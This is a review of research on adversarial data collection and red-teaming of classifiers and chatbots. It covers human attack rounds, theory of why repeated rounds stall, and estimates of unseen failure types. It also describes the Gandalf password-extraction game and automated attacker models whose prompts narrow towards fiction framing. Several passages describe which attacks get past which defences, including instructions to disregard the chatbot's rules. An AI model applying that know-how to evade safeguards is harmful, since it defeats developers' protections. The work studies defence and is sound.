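The change of method between the first and second rounds may explain the jump better than the extra round does. Annotators invented whatever they liked in the first round, but in the second the researchers gave them a list of known weak points in hate speech classifiers. Half of the second-round entries were minimal edits that reversed the correct label, for instance by changing the target of an attack from a minority to the local council. Annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's prediction. The team also had to ban templates,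 sentences in which annotators changed only the name of the group. Annotators had used them partly to cover many groups and partly because a sentence that had fooled the classifier once would fool it again.

The researchers tested their classifiers on HateCheck, as Goldzycher and colleagues later did. Accuracy rose from 60% for the starting classifier to 95% for the one trained on three adversarial rounds. This is the largest gain on outside data in any of these collections, but the list of weak points resembled the weaknesses that HateCheck tests. The researchers noted this and found 21 sentences that appeared in both, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They also warned that a good HateCheck score shows only that a classifier lacks certain weaknesses. They collected no ordinary data for comparison, so it is unknown how much 30,000 ordinary entries from the same trained annotators would have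 raised accuracy.

### Imitating the attackers

If people's attacks share features across rounds, a program that learns to imitate the early attacks might prepare a model for later ones. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* tested this on Adversarial NLI. The researchers trained a text generator, T5, on only the first round's attacks. They chose a generator no better at the task than the BERT model they wanted to protect, so that any gain would come from the imitation rather than from a more capable generator.

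They built two versions. The first, "direct imitation", received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis in the style of the human attackers. The second added a small classifier that nudged each new word towards the intended label. It tended to recombine phrases it had seen. For example, it combined a sentence about the growing population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had increased.

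For comparison, they also trained BERT on three kinds of machine-made attack that did not imitate people. TextFooler replaces the words that matter most to a prediction with near-synonyms. BERT-Attack uses BERT to choose the substitutes, and CT-GAN generates new text with a different kind of network. All the models in the table below also trained on the real first-round attacks, but not on the later rounds.

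| Added to the first round's data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation with label steering | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |

The best imitations of human attacks raised accuracy from 32.5% to 43.4% on the second round and from 29.4% to 40.2% on the third, though each result came from a different version of the generator. The attacks that didn't resemble human ones reduced accuracy on the first two rounds. On the third they made little difference or helped slightly, but every score there was below chance.

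Bad labels alone don't seem to explain the harm. Swapping a word can change what a sentence implies, and when the researchers checked 100 TextFooler examples by hand, only 51 had the right label. But only 39 of 100 direct imitations had the right label, and training on those still helped. The attack's success rate didn't predict the benefit either. TextFooler's examples fooled BERT more often than the imitations did, yet training on them helped less. The researchers could not explain why. Label accuracy and attack success rate, the usual ways of judging a batch of attacks, therefore don't show a developer whether training on it will help against the next attackers.

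The third-round result is surprising compared with Nie and colleagues' result. Their BERT scored 33.4% on the third round's test after they added 45,000 real attacks from the second round to its training data. A nearly identical BERT scored about 40% with only imitations of first-round attacks added. The first round's data must have contained more that was useful for later rounds than BERT had learned from it, and the researchers suspect that repeating the same ideas in slightly different settings helped BERT learn them.

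This is good evidence that human attacks have patterns that persist across rounds, but much weaker evidence of robustness to an adaptive attacker, because the later rounds had already been collected against other models and nobody attacked the improved BERT. Its accuracy on the ordinary NLI datasets also fell. In the repeat experiment on hate speech, the better version of the generator gained only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the measurement uncertainty.

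### Bowman and Dahl's objection

The missing "when" questions are an example of the dropped skills Bowman and Dahl had warned about. They also pointed out that a new model can score well on an adversarial test just by making different mistakes from the model in the loop, because examples of the new model's own mistakes never got into the test. They said this encourages building models that are "different without being better".

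Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four ordinary test sets, then ranked all 18 on what remained. The rankings changed with the choice of filter. A model never rose in the ranking when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and it nearly always fell by several places. Filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. There is less evidence that human-written tests also disadvantage their target model, but RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI that people had written against it. Phang and colleagues declined to draw strong conclusions from so few datasets.

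Mixing ordinary examples into the training data is the natural way to address the worry that a model will lose skills. More rounds of collection may also help, because a lost skill is a new weakness that the next round's writers have a reason to exploit.

Mixing in ordinary data prevents some of the damage. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their adversarial data alone, it scored 83.5% on SNLI, an ordinary NLI dataset. With ordinary data added, it scored 92.6%, the same as a model trained without adversarial data. Bartolo and colleagues found the same on SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 86.3 when trained on ordinary questions alone and 86.5 when the questions written against it were mixed in, while its score on those adversarial questions rose from 26.7 to 45.9. But in both experiments, the ordinary test questions came from the same dataset as the ordinary training data, so the results show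 that the model kept its performance on that dataset, not that it does well on data from elsewhere.

Kaushik and colleagues combined each new set of questions with 23,100 existing ones from Natural Questions, then used other data to test models trained on these mixtures. The RoBERTa averages are again calculated from their published scores.

| RoBERTa's training questions | 3 adversarial sets | 12 outside sets |
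|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Plus those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Plus random draw from the same writers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Even with mixing, RoBERTa did worse on outside data with the questions selected for success than with no new questions at all. The random draw worked much better, raising scores on the adversarial tests by ten points with no loss elsewhere. Scores on outside data were still slightly lower than with ordinary questions, by 0.7 points for RoBERTa and 1.8 for BERT.

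A developer who wants the benefits of adversarial collection should therefore probably keep the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. Nie and colleagues included failed attacks in their training sets, which may partly explain why their models lost so little on ordinary data. They also found that training on confirmed model failures improved RoBERTa more than training on unconfirmed examples, but they measured this on adversarial data. The share of adversarial questions in the training data may matter too. It was a third in Kaushik and colleagues' mixtures and only about a tenth in Bartolo and colleagues'. Elangovan and colleagues' rule of thumb was 10 to 30%, so a smaller share of selected failures might have done less harm.

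One clear case supports the other half of the reply, that later rounds fix problems earlier ones cause. After its first adversarial round, Vidgen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 91% of HateCheck's hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than before. The first round's entries had been 65% hateful, and the classifier was apparently labelling too much as hateful. In the next two rounds half the entries were harmless, many of them edited versions of hateful ones, and accuracy on harmless sentences rose to 93%. But this improvement also depended on the researchers noticing problems and changing their instructions. The twenty-round experiment used the same procedure throughout, and its extra rounds brought no advantage on outside data.

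### How far the results apply to current models

The models in these experiments date from about 2016 to 2021 and are much smaller than current language models. Bartolo and colleagues' results show that the benefit of adversarial data depends on the model. BiDAF learned almost nothing from the kind of questions it had answered incorrectly, and scored lower on them after training on such questions than after training on ordinary ones. BERT and RoBERTa learned a lot from the same data. A current model might generalize more broadly from each failure than RoBERTa could, and training on 11,000 narrow examples would probably disrupt its existing abilities less.

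However, writers who earn a bonus for fooling a model will still avoid whatever it does well, and a very capable model leaves them a smaller and odder set of questions. Recent work doesn't settle which effect is larger. Kazoom and colleagues were still training a small version of RoBERTa in 2026. A more informative experiment would repeat the randomised trial with a current model in the loop, keep the failed attacks, and test on a similar range of outside data.

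## Mathematical models of repeated collection

Only one of the experiments with human writers ran for more than four rounds, so the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen after forty. A mathematical model can cover any number of rounds, but it requires assumptions about how the learner and the contributors behave. Shirali and colleagues built the main model and proved that progress in it can stall after three rounds. A simpler calculation, about how many kinds of failure contributors ever write down, gives a separate reason to expect a plateau.

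### The learner, the annotators and the mixture

Shirali and colleagues begin their model with a target distribution, which gives a probability to every input that matters. For the chat filter, these inputs would be the messages it will receive in use, weighted by how often they occur. A classifier's error rate is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from this distribution. They first assume that every input has one correct label and that the learner could in principle produce a classifier with no errors.

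A round has three steps:

1. The learner trains on the current mixture of data and returns a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on that mixture.
2. Annotators find every input in the target distribution that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The organisers add these errors to the mixture as a new part. The starting data and each round's errors all have equal weight.

After the last round, all the classifiers vote on each input and the majority decides.

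Shirali and colleagues deliberately assumed that annotators find every error. No real crowd does, but a stall is more worrying if it happens even with perfect annotators. They also ignored the limits of finite samples, so ε is the error that remains when the learner has done its best with unlimited data. The aim is to get well below ε.

### Three rounds with a perfect learner

Suppose ε is zero. The first classifier makes no mistakes on the starting data, but it may fail on inputs those data leave out. The annotators find all of these failures, and the organisers add them to the mixture. The second classifier makes no mistakes on its training data, so it gets these inputs right, but it may fail on others. The third gets right everything that either of the first two got wrong. No two of the three classifiers share an error, and a majority vote is wrong only where at least two of them are,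 so the vote is always correct.

None of the three has to be perfect by itself. Each classifier with an error rate above 1% adds more than 1% of the target distribution to the training data, so there can be at most 100 such classifiers, however long the process runs. But they can appear at any point, so the newest model may be one of them.

### An imperfect learner

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the starting data match the target. The second classifier trains on a mixture that is half ordinary data and half the first classifier's errors. It may get 5% of this mixture wrong. If all its mistakes fall in the half made up of the first classifier's errors, it repeats 10% of those errors. The third classifier's mixture has three equal parts, so it may repeat up to 15% of either predecessor's errors.

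By the same reasoning, the first classifier's error rate on the target is at most ε and the second's is at most 2ε. The probability that two classifiers fail together is then at most

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon\cdot 2\varepsilon}_{\text{first and second}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon}_{\text{first and third}}+\underbrace{2\varepsilon\cdot 3\varepsilon}_{\text{second and third}}=11\varepsilon^2 .$$

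For ε = 0.05 the bound is 2.75%, compared with 5% for a single classifier. For ε = 0.01 it is 0.11%, compared with 1%, a much larger relative improvement. The bound is loose because the second classifier can't reach its maximum error rate on both halves of the mixture at once.

If the starting data differ from the target, the bound has a second term, 8εd, where d is the largest difference between how often any two of the learner's possible classifiers disagree on the starting distribution and how often the same two disagree on the target. With d = 0.1, the first classifier's error rate on the target could be as high as 15%, and the vote's could be 6.75%.

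The theorem about stalling covers every number of rounds from three upwards. Whatever weights the organisers give to the parts of the mixture and to the votes, there is a target distribution, and a sequence of classifiers that obeys all the rules, for which the vote's error rate is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

For ε = 0.05 this is about 0.03%, or one input in 3,200. The proof requires 1/ε to be a whole number. It also requires the learner's VC dimension (the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way) to be at least 8/ε², which is 3,200 here. Large neural networks almost certainly meet this condition. A companion theorem gives a similar bound for some very simple classifiers, under an extra condition on the starting data.

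Shirali and colleagues conclude that three rounds are optimal. This is true of the order of magnitude, ε², but the constants differ so much that the guarantee of 2.75% is 88 times the floor of 0.03%. Neither theorem rules out steady progress from the guarantee to the floor over further rounds.

### How an error survives forty rounds

An example with 3,200 equally likely messages illustrates the proof. One of them is the insult written as a film quotation. The first classifier gets 40 messages wrong, the film quotation and 39 others, and the annotators report all 40. The second classifier has learned the 39 but still misses the film quotation, along with 39 new messages. This repeats in every round up to the fortieth.

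All forty classifiers satisfy the rules. The film quotation is one of the 40 messages in each batch of errors, or 2.5%. The 40 messages that a classifier gets wrong make up 1.25% of the ordinary data. The classifier's error rate on the whole mixture therefore stays below 5%. The annotators have found the film quotation forty times, and the organisers have added it to the training data each time, but every classifier still gets it wrong, so no vote among them can correct it.

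Forgetting can begin after the fortieth round. The mixture now has 41 parts, and the first batch of errors makes up only 2.4% of it. The learner can return the first classifier again, with all its original mistakes, and still keep its error on the mixture just under 5%. It can then reuse the second classifier, and so on indefinitely. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, a model's loss of earlier abilities as it trains on new material.

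The common remedy for forgetting is to replay old examples. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a chatbot defence that updates itself during an attack and also trains on a random selection of older harmful and harmless prompts. It also damps updates that repeat the direction of earlier ones, because an attacker who keeps rewording one prompt could otherwise push the model too far in that direction. But replay alone would not remove the floor in Shirali and colleagues' model, where the organisers already keep every old example. The learner forgets because each old batch is a shrinking share of the whole. The model's organisers can only change the weight of a whole batch, whereas a real developer could compare the batches, notice the film quotation in all forty and give that message extra weight.

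The share of ordinary data shrinks in the same way. With equal weights, ordinary data make up a twentieth of the mixture by the twentieth round, so a learner allowed a 5% error rate could get all of them wrong. This is an extreme version of the skill loss seen in the human collections. If the organisers kept ordinary data at half the mixture, the error rate on them could not exceed 10%, though the ε²/8 floor would remain.

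### Wrong labels

Suppose next that 10% of the inputs have labels no better than coin tosses, perhaps because people disagree about what counts as offensive. Any classifier will disagree with about half of these labels, so it will appear to be wrong on about 5% of all inputs. With ε = 0.05, it makes real mistakes on at most another 5%. So at least half of the "errors" in the first batch are noise. The organisers mix this batch equally with the starting data, which is 10% noise, so at least 30% of the next round's training data is noise.

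In the general theorem, a share δ of the inputs have random labels, and δ is larger than ε. Those inputs keep at least a constant share of the training mixture for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. A better learner makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer real errors to dilute the noise. However, after δ/ε rounds the proof guarantees a share of only about 5.6%, which in this example is less than the noisy share of the starting data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noise comes to dominate the data over a long collection.

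Checking labels is the obvious defence, and its results in the twenty-round experiment fit the theory. Wallace and colleagues kept a hypothesis if three checkers agreed on its label or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. These checks and the removal of malformed sentences eliminated 30% of the 11,000 hypotheses in the ordinary arm, 35% in the static arm and 37% in the dynamic arm. Writers who try to fool a model seem to produce more disputed examples, though the difference is modest. The dynamic arm performed best despite having less training data, with about 6,900 checked examples against the ordinary arm's 7,700.

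### Nested collection and boosting

The film quotation remains misclassified because annotators always look for the errors of one classifier, and it is a small part of those errors. In Shirali and colleagues' nested design, annotators look for the vote's errors instead. After three rounds, the vote gets only the film quotation wrong. The organisers mix the vote's errors equally with the starting data, so the film quotation makes up half of the mixture, and a learner allowed 5% error has to get it right. Three more rounds start from this mixture and produce a second vote. The organisers put the errors of both votes into the mixture for a third set of three rounds, and a final vote combines the three results.

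The nested design guarantees an error rate of order ε³, which improves on the simple design's ε² when ε is small. If the starting data match the target, the explicit bound is 543ε³, which is lower than the simple design's 11ε² only when ε is below about 2%. For ε = 0.01, the nested design guarantees an error rate of at most 0.054%, compared with 0.11% for the simple one. For ε = 0.05, the nested bound is 6.8%, which is useless because a single classifier already has an error rate of 5%.

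Shirali and colleagues proved that the nested design can get stuck at an error of ε³/2, so adding a second layer doesn't always square the error again, to order ε⁴. A third layer would need 27 rounds, more than any human project has run. The organisers also can't save time by running the sets of rounds separately, because the annotators might find the same weaknesses in each.

The paper's appendix describes another approach, in which the model grows instead of the dataset. In each round the learner trains a classifier on the current model's weak points and adds it to the model with a suitable weight. One version resembles AdaBoost, a classic "boosting" algorithm that raises the weight of each individual example the model gets wrong. Its error rate after t rounds is at most

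$$e^{-(1-2\varepsilon)^2t/2}.$$

For ε = 0.05, this is 1.7% after ten rounds and 0.03% after twenty, and it keeps falling towards zero. A film quotation that the model kept missing would gain weight until a new classifier had to learn it.

But this version requires summing over every possible input. It also requires samples from the true target distribution, which a developer may not have. Another version needs only the inputs that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong, but its guarantee gets weaker as the number of possible inputs grows, and for text that number is enormous. Shirali and colleagues consider neither version practical.

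### Simulations on pictures and sentences

The theorem proves that bad sequences exist, but not how often they occur. To find out, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process, without human participants, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They first trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, which guaranteed that an error-free classifier existed. They then trained a series of new networks, raising the weight of the examples each one got wrong, and combined the votes of all the networks trained so far. They ran the series 100 times on the pictures and 50 times on the sentence pairs.

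On both datasets the vote's error rate levelled off above zero, even though zero was attainable. The runs that ended worst tended to resemble the bad sequence from the proof, in which the errors that classifiers share are also the vote's errors. On the pictures, resemblance over the first four rounds correlated at 0.46 with the error rate after 25 rounds, while the error rate at round four correlated at only 0.18, which could be chance. On the sentences, early resemblance correlated at 0.68 with the final error rate. A developer might therefore learn more from checking whether successive models share failures than from the latest score.

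The networks in the simulations had only 40,000 parameters for the pictures and 120,000 for the sentences, compared with 355 million in the model that Wallace and colleagues used. Shirali and colleagues also measured the error rate on the same examples that the networks trained on. A large network could probably memorize all of them, and it would then behave much like the perfect learner. The plateau is good evidence that small networks stop improving even when nobody designs the problem to make them stop, but it's weak evidence about large networks.

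### Progress after the third round

The twenty-round experiment, in which the dynamic data took the lead only after the fourth round, is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows good sequences as well as bad ones. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a research summary from Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

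The best model in the experiment also got 15.6% of the expert questions wrong, far above the theoretical floor, which is 0.5% even for a learner with ε = 0.2. The experiment's rounds were also much smaller than the theory's. Shirali and colleagues assume that annotators return every error the classifier makes, while Wallace and colleagues' writers produced 550 sentences per round, many of which did not fool the model. Twenty such rounds may amount to less than one theoretical round. Wallace and colleagues also tested a single retrained model, so the guarantee for a vote of three models doesn't apply.

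For the same reasons, the levelling-off near round twenty doesn't confirm the theorem. In their abstract, Shirali and colleagues describe their theory as "a causal explanation for observed bottlenecks in empirical work", which is more than their proofs and simulations establish. Forgetting, disputed labels, tired writers and ordinary diminishing returns could all flatten the curve. One could test for forgetting directly by giving the round-twenty model the sentences that fooled earlier versions and counting how many fool it.

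Both the guarantee and the floor concern average error. With ε = 0.05, the error rate could fall from 5% to 0.03%, a 160-fold improvement, before reaching the floor. But an adaptive attacker would need only the film quotation, which gets past all forty versions of the filter.

### Failures that contributors have not written yet

Real contributors write only what occurs to them, so they can leave out many types of failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model can fail in 1,100 ways. A hundred common types make up 99% of what contributors write, and a thousand rare types make up the other 1%. If the types within each group are equally likely, the next example has a one in 100,000 chance of being any particular rare type.

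If type *i* has probability *pᵢ*, then *n* independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of unseen types, and the expected share of future examples that will belong to them, are

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n .$$

After 1,000 examples, contributors have almost certainly written every common type. After 10,000, the expected number of unseen rare types is

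$$1000\times(1-0.00001)^{10000}\approx 905 .$$

These 905 types make up only 0.9% of what contributors write. If training has fixed every type they have written, more than 99% of their next batch will fail to fool the model, and the developer may well conclude that the work is finished even though the data cover just 195 of the 1,100 types. An attacker who picked a type at random would succeed about 82% of the time. Ten times as much data would still leave an expected 368 rare types unseen, and bringing that number below one would take about 700,000 examples.

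The calculation assumes that contributors keep drawing on the same mixture of ideas. Dynamic collection is meant to change that mixture. If it worked perfectly, contributors would write only rare types, all equally often, and would find practically every type within another 10,000 examples. But they would need to know where to find the rare types. If they keep trying their old ideas and the model handles 99% of them correctly, the 10,000 must include failed attempts, and the figure of 905 still holds.

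A real developer doesn't know how many types exist, let alone how likely each one is. The Good–Turing estimate gets around this by counting the types that appear exactly once. If there are *K*₁ of them among *n* examples, the estimated probability that the next example belongs to an unseen type is

$$\hat{M}=\frac{K_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that removing an example eliminates its type from the collection only if that type occurred once, so *K*₁/*n* is the share of examples that would have been new had they come last. In the illustration, contributors would write about 90 rare types exactly once, and 90/10,000 gives the correct 0.9%.

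Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018). The paper applies it to fuzzing, the automated testing of software with large numbers of generated inputs. When the tests so far have exposed no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that one remains undiscovered. The bound covers only errors within the fuzzer's search space, and in adversarial collection it covers only what the same contributors would write next under the same rules.

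The estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the guarantee is that the estimate falls within about 5.1 percentage points of the true share, so an estimate of 0.9% is compatible with a true share of almost 6%. The typical error in the illustration would be much smaller, about 0.1 points, but a developer could not know that beforehand. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) states that no estimator of the unseen share can have a small relative error for every distribution. This limit matters most when the unseen share is tiny and the developer wants to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

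### When one repair fixes several types

The calculation so far assumes that training on one type repairs only that type. Suppose instead that the rare types form groups of ten, and that one example from a group repairs all ten. Each group then has a probability of one in 10,000, and after 10,000 examples contributors have missed about 37% of the groups. The expected number of unrepaired rare types falls from 905 to 368, or to less than one if each group contains a hundred types.

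| Rare types that one example repairs | Unrepaired after 1,000 examples | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 905 | 368 |
| 10 | 905 | 368 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 368 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

A repair that covers ten types of attack has the same effect as collecting ten times the data. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is therefore about how many types one repair covers. That number can't be determined by arithmetic alone, but scaling experiments have since measured how far training against one kind of attack protects against others.

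Repairs can also be less effective than the calculation assumes. A type that appears once among 10,000 examples is 0.01% of the data, while the film quotation survived at 2.5%. If only one example in ten has a lasting effect on the model, 10,000 examples have the effect of 1,000, and 990 rare types remain.

Statisticians have extended the Good–Turing method to cases where similarity matters. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) studies the probability that a new example will not be close to any example in the collection. One can estimate this probability by removing each example in turn and checking whether any other is close to it. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) estimated the probability that a new example will resemble some value that the collection contains exactly once, or exactly *k* times. Each value has a "neighbourhood" of similar values, and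 these neighbourhoods may overlap in any way. Yi proved that the worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than it is for exact matches.

A developer could use such estimates to judge how much of the next batch will resemble failures already in the data. But Yi's result requires the developer to define similarity in advance, and the obvious definitions may not match how the model learns. For example, one repair may fix both the joke about parents who live abroad and the joke about the lodger, even though they share few words. The filter may also need separate repairs for an insult and the same insult in quotation marks, which are nearly identical.

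### A model that includes the attacker

None of these calculations includes someone who deliberately chooses the worst input. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a game between an attacker, who writes prompts, and a defender, who answers them. A reward model scores each answer between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it.

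Liu and colleagues proved that the defender's answer to every prompt is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the proof, the defender can always refuse and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, so the game would not have been at equilibrium.

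This is the kind of guarantee that average error cannot give, but it has gaps. "Safe" means a score of at least zero from the reward model, which can be wrong, and a chatbot that refused every request would qualify. *MAGIC* (2026), which offers a stronger theorem for a turn-based version of the game, points out that Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over the defender's possible answers. If the defender gave a harmless answer scoring 0.2 nine times out of ten and a harmful one scoring −1 the tenth time, its average score would be 0.08, and the prompt would count as safe.

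The larger difficulty is reaching equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is challenging in practice. At equilibrium, by definition, no better attack exists. In their actual training, the attacker is a language model that rewrites seed prompts. If it stops finding successful attacks, training may have reached equilibrium, or there may be successful attacks that the model can't find.

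## Studies of how varied the attacks are

The optimistic prediction depends on contributors continually finding new kinds of failure, but many contributors could submit the same few ideas in different words. Researchers have measured the variety of both human and automated attacks, though their methods differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

### Variety of wording and variety of weakness

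Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. The two statements about the bridge required the same date arithmetic but shared few words. An insult that the chat filter blocks can get through almost unchanged when presented as a film quotation.

Researchers have several ways of measuring how varied a set of attacks is:

- Word overlap counts the words or short phrases that two attacks share.
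- Embedding distance compares attacks by meaning. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar texts similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
- Family labels sort attacks into named groups, such as role-play or disguised spelling.
- Blocking patterns show which of several defences stop each attack.

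Blocking patterns give the most direct evidence about weaknesses, since two attacks that exploit the same weakness should usually fail against the same defences. Word overlap gives the least direct evidence, because a word-overlap measure would score the statements about the bridge as quite different from each other and the film quotation as a near-copy of the blocked insult.

### Small groups and individual habits

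Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own experience as attackers in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They wrote 100 questions on the Dynabench platform to fool a static question-answering model, about half of them alone and the rest in live sessions of two or three people.

| People in the session | Questions | Fooled the model | Working time per success, all people added together | Length of session per success |
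|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 21 | 26 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 2 | 37 | 19 | 46 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 74 minutes | 25 minutes |

The last column follows from dividing the total working time by the number of people. A group of three fooled the model about as often per hour as one person did, whereas three people working separately might have fooled it three times as often. The writers agreed only weakly to moderately on how likely each question was to fool the model, and Romero Diaz and colleagues suspect that the groups lost time debating. The sample is very small, and the groups' members changed between sessions.

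They did not measure how varied the questions were, so the experiment can't show whether groups found more kinds of failure. They do describe one trick that spread among them. After noticing that the model preferred the shortest possible answer, they began writing questions that demanded a complete one. They also did better on subjects they knew, fooling the model with all 4 of their questions about science but only 8 of 23 about sport. Writers who follow sport might have found failures that these three missed.

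Annotation artifacts can also come from the habits of individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) investigated this bias in language-understanding datasets, including MNLI. If artifacts do come from individual habits, 10,000 examples from five people are a narrower sample than 10,000 from five hundred, which is a reason to recruit more people even if none of them is especially inventive.

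### A public game with 15,000 players

Gandalf is a web game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, ran a randomised version for about five weeks in late 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Each level had a different defence. One gave the chatbot detailed instructions, another filtered for forbidden words, and another used a second model to check the conversation. The last level combined all three.

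Players often submitted slight variants of the same attack, so the number of prompts overstates how varied the collection is. The researchers also published a smaller set of about 36,000 prompts, which includes only each player's last prompt on each level and contains fewer near-duplicates.

The researchers sorted the attacks into nine overlapping categories, including persuasion, requests for partial hints, foreign languages and requests for fiction. They labelled 100 to 200 examples per category by hand, and a small classifier then assigned the labels. Because the researchers had fixed the list of categories, the labels cannot show whether later players brought new kinds of attack. The Good–Turing estimate would not help either, because no category this broad is likely to occur exactly once among 280,000 prompts, so the estimate would put the share of unseen types at zero. Finding out would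 require dividing the attacks into much finer types and counting how many new ones appeared as players joined.

The blocking patterns are more informative about weaknesses. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompts from the middle levels, removed those that a basic defence already stopped, and sent the rest to each of the three separate defences. Of these, 87% were blocked by at least one defence, but only 14.5% were blocked by all three. One defence being weaker than the others could explain part of this gap, but a difference in strength alone can't explain why each defence blocked some attacks that the other two missed. The players as a group were therefore exploiting several distinct weaknesses.

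The chatbot's task also changed which attacks worked. In one version of the game it answered open questions, and in another it summarised whatever text the player supplied. Attacks that told the chatbot to disregard its instructions succeeded about 20% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, after adjustment for the model and the defence. A developer who wants new kinds of attack may therefore gain more from changing the target than from recruiting many more players. Similarly, when researchers collected hate speech written by people, they got new material by changing the writers' instructions.

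Gandalf can't show how players would respond to a model that learned from their attacks, because each level's defences stayed the same. All the players were also trying to get a password, so the game covers only a narrow part of what attackers might try to do.

### An attacker that learns from success

A language model can write attacks much faster than people can, and a developer can train it to get better at this. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used three models in a loop:

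1. The attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests.
2. The defender, a smaller chatbot, answers every attack.
3. The judge, a classifier, marks each attack as a success or a failure.
4. The attacker trains on these marks.
5. After every second pass, the defender trains to refuse a selection of the successful attacks, and to keep answering harmless requests.

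The attacker's training compares the 16 attacks on one request with each other. If *rᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score of attack *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the 16 marks. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If two of the 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and attacks with negative scores less likely. If 14 succeed, each success scores only +0.4, and the two failures score −2.6 each. An attack gets no credit for being different from the rest.

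To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every update. The measure of retained diversity is

$$\text{retained diversity}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

where *d_b(u)* is the average cosine distance between the attacks on request *b* after *u* updates. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means that they have lost a quarter of their spread.

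In three runs, retained diversity fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 updates. The attacker's first attempt initially succeeded on at most one of the 26 requests, but by the end it succeeded on 58 to 85% of them.

The runs differed much more by attack family. At the end of the first run, 79% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. At the end of the third, this family made up only 32%, and three others had sizeable shares. The two runs had almost the same retained diversity, 0.64 and 0.62, so a developer could not tell from the embedding distance whether the attacker was using one main approach or four. The family labels are rough, because an automatic procedure assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions.

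### Retraining the defender delayed the narrowing

If old attacks stop working on a retrained defender, the attacker should have to look for new ones. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this with three setups. One retrained the defender as before, one left it frozen, and one retrained it but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the attacker.

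| Arm | Retained diversity after 12 iterations | After 24 iterations | First fell below 0.75 | Attacks succeeding after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | Iteration 16 | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | Iteration 10 | 67% |
| Retrained defender, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | Iteration 19 | 53% |

The success rates all refer to attacks on the original, untrained defender, which makes the arms comparable.

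After 12 iterations, the attacker facing a retrained defender had kept most of its variety, while the one facing a fixed defender had lost half. By iteration 24 the two were almost equally varied, and the remaining difference of 0.033 is small enough to be chance. Retraining the defender delayed the loss of variety by about six iterations but did not prevent it. If the experiment had stopped at iteration 12, it would have suggested that retraining does prevent the loss, much as a twenty-round data collection would have favoured ordinary data if it had stopped after four rounds.

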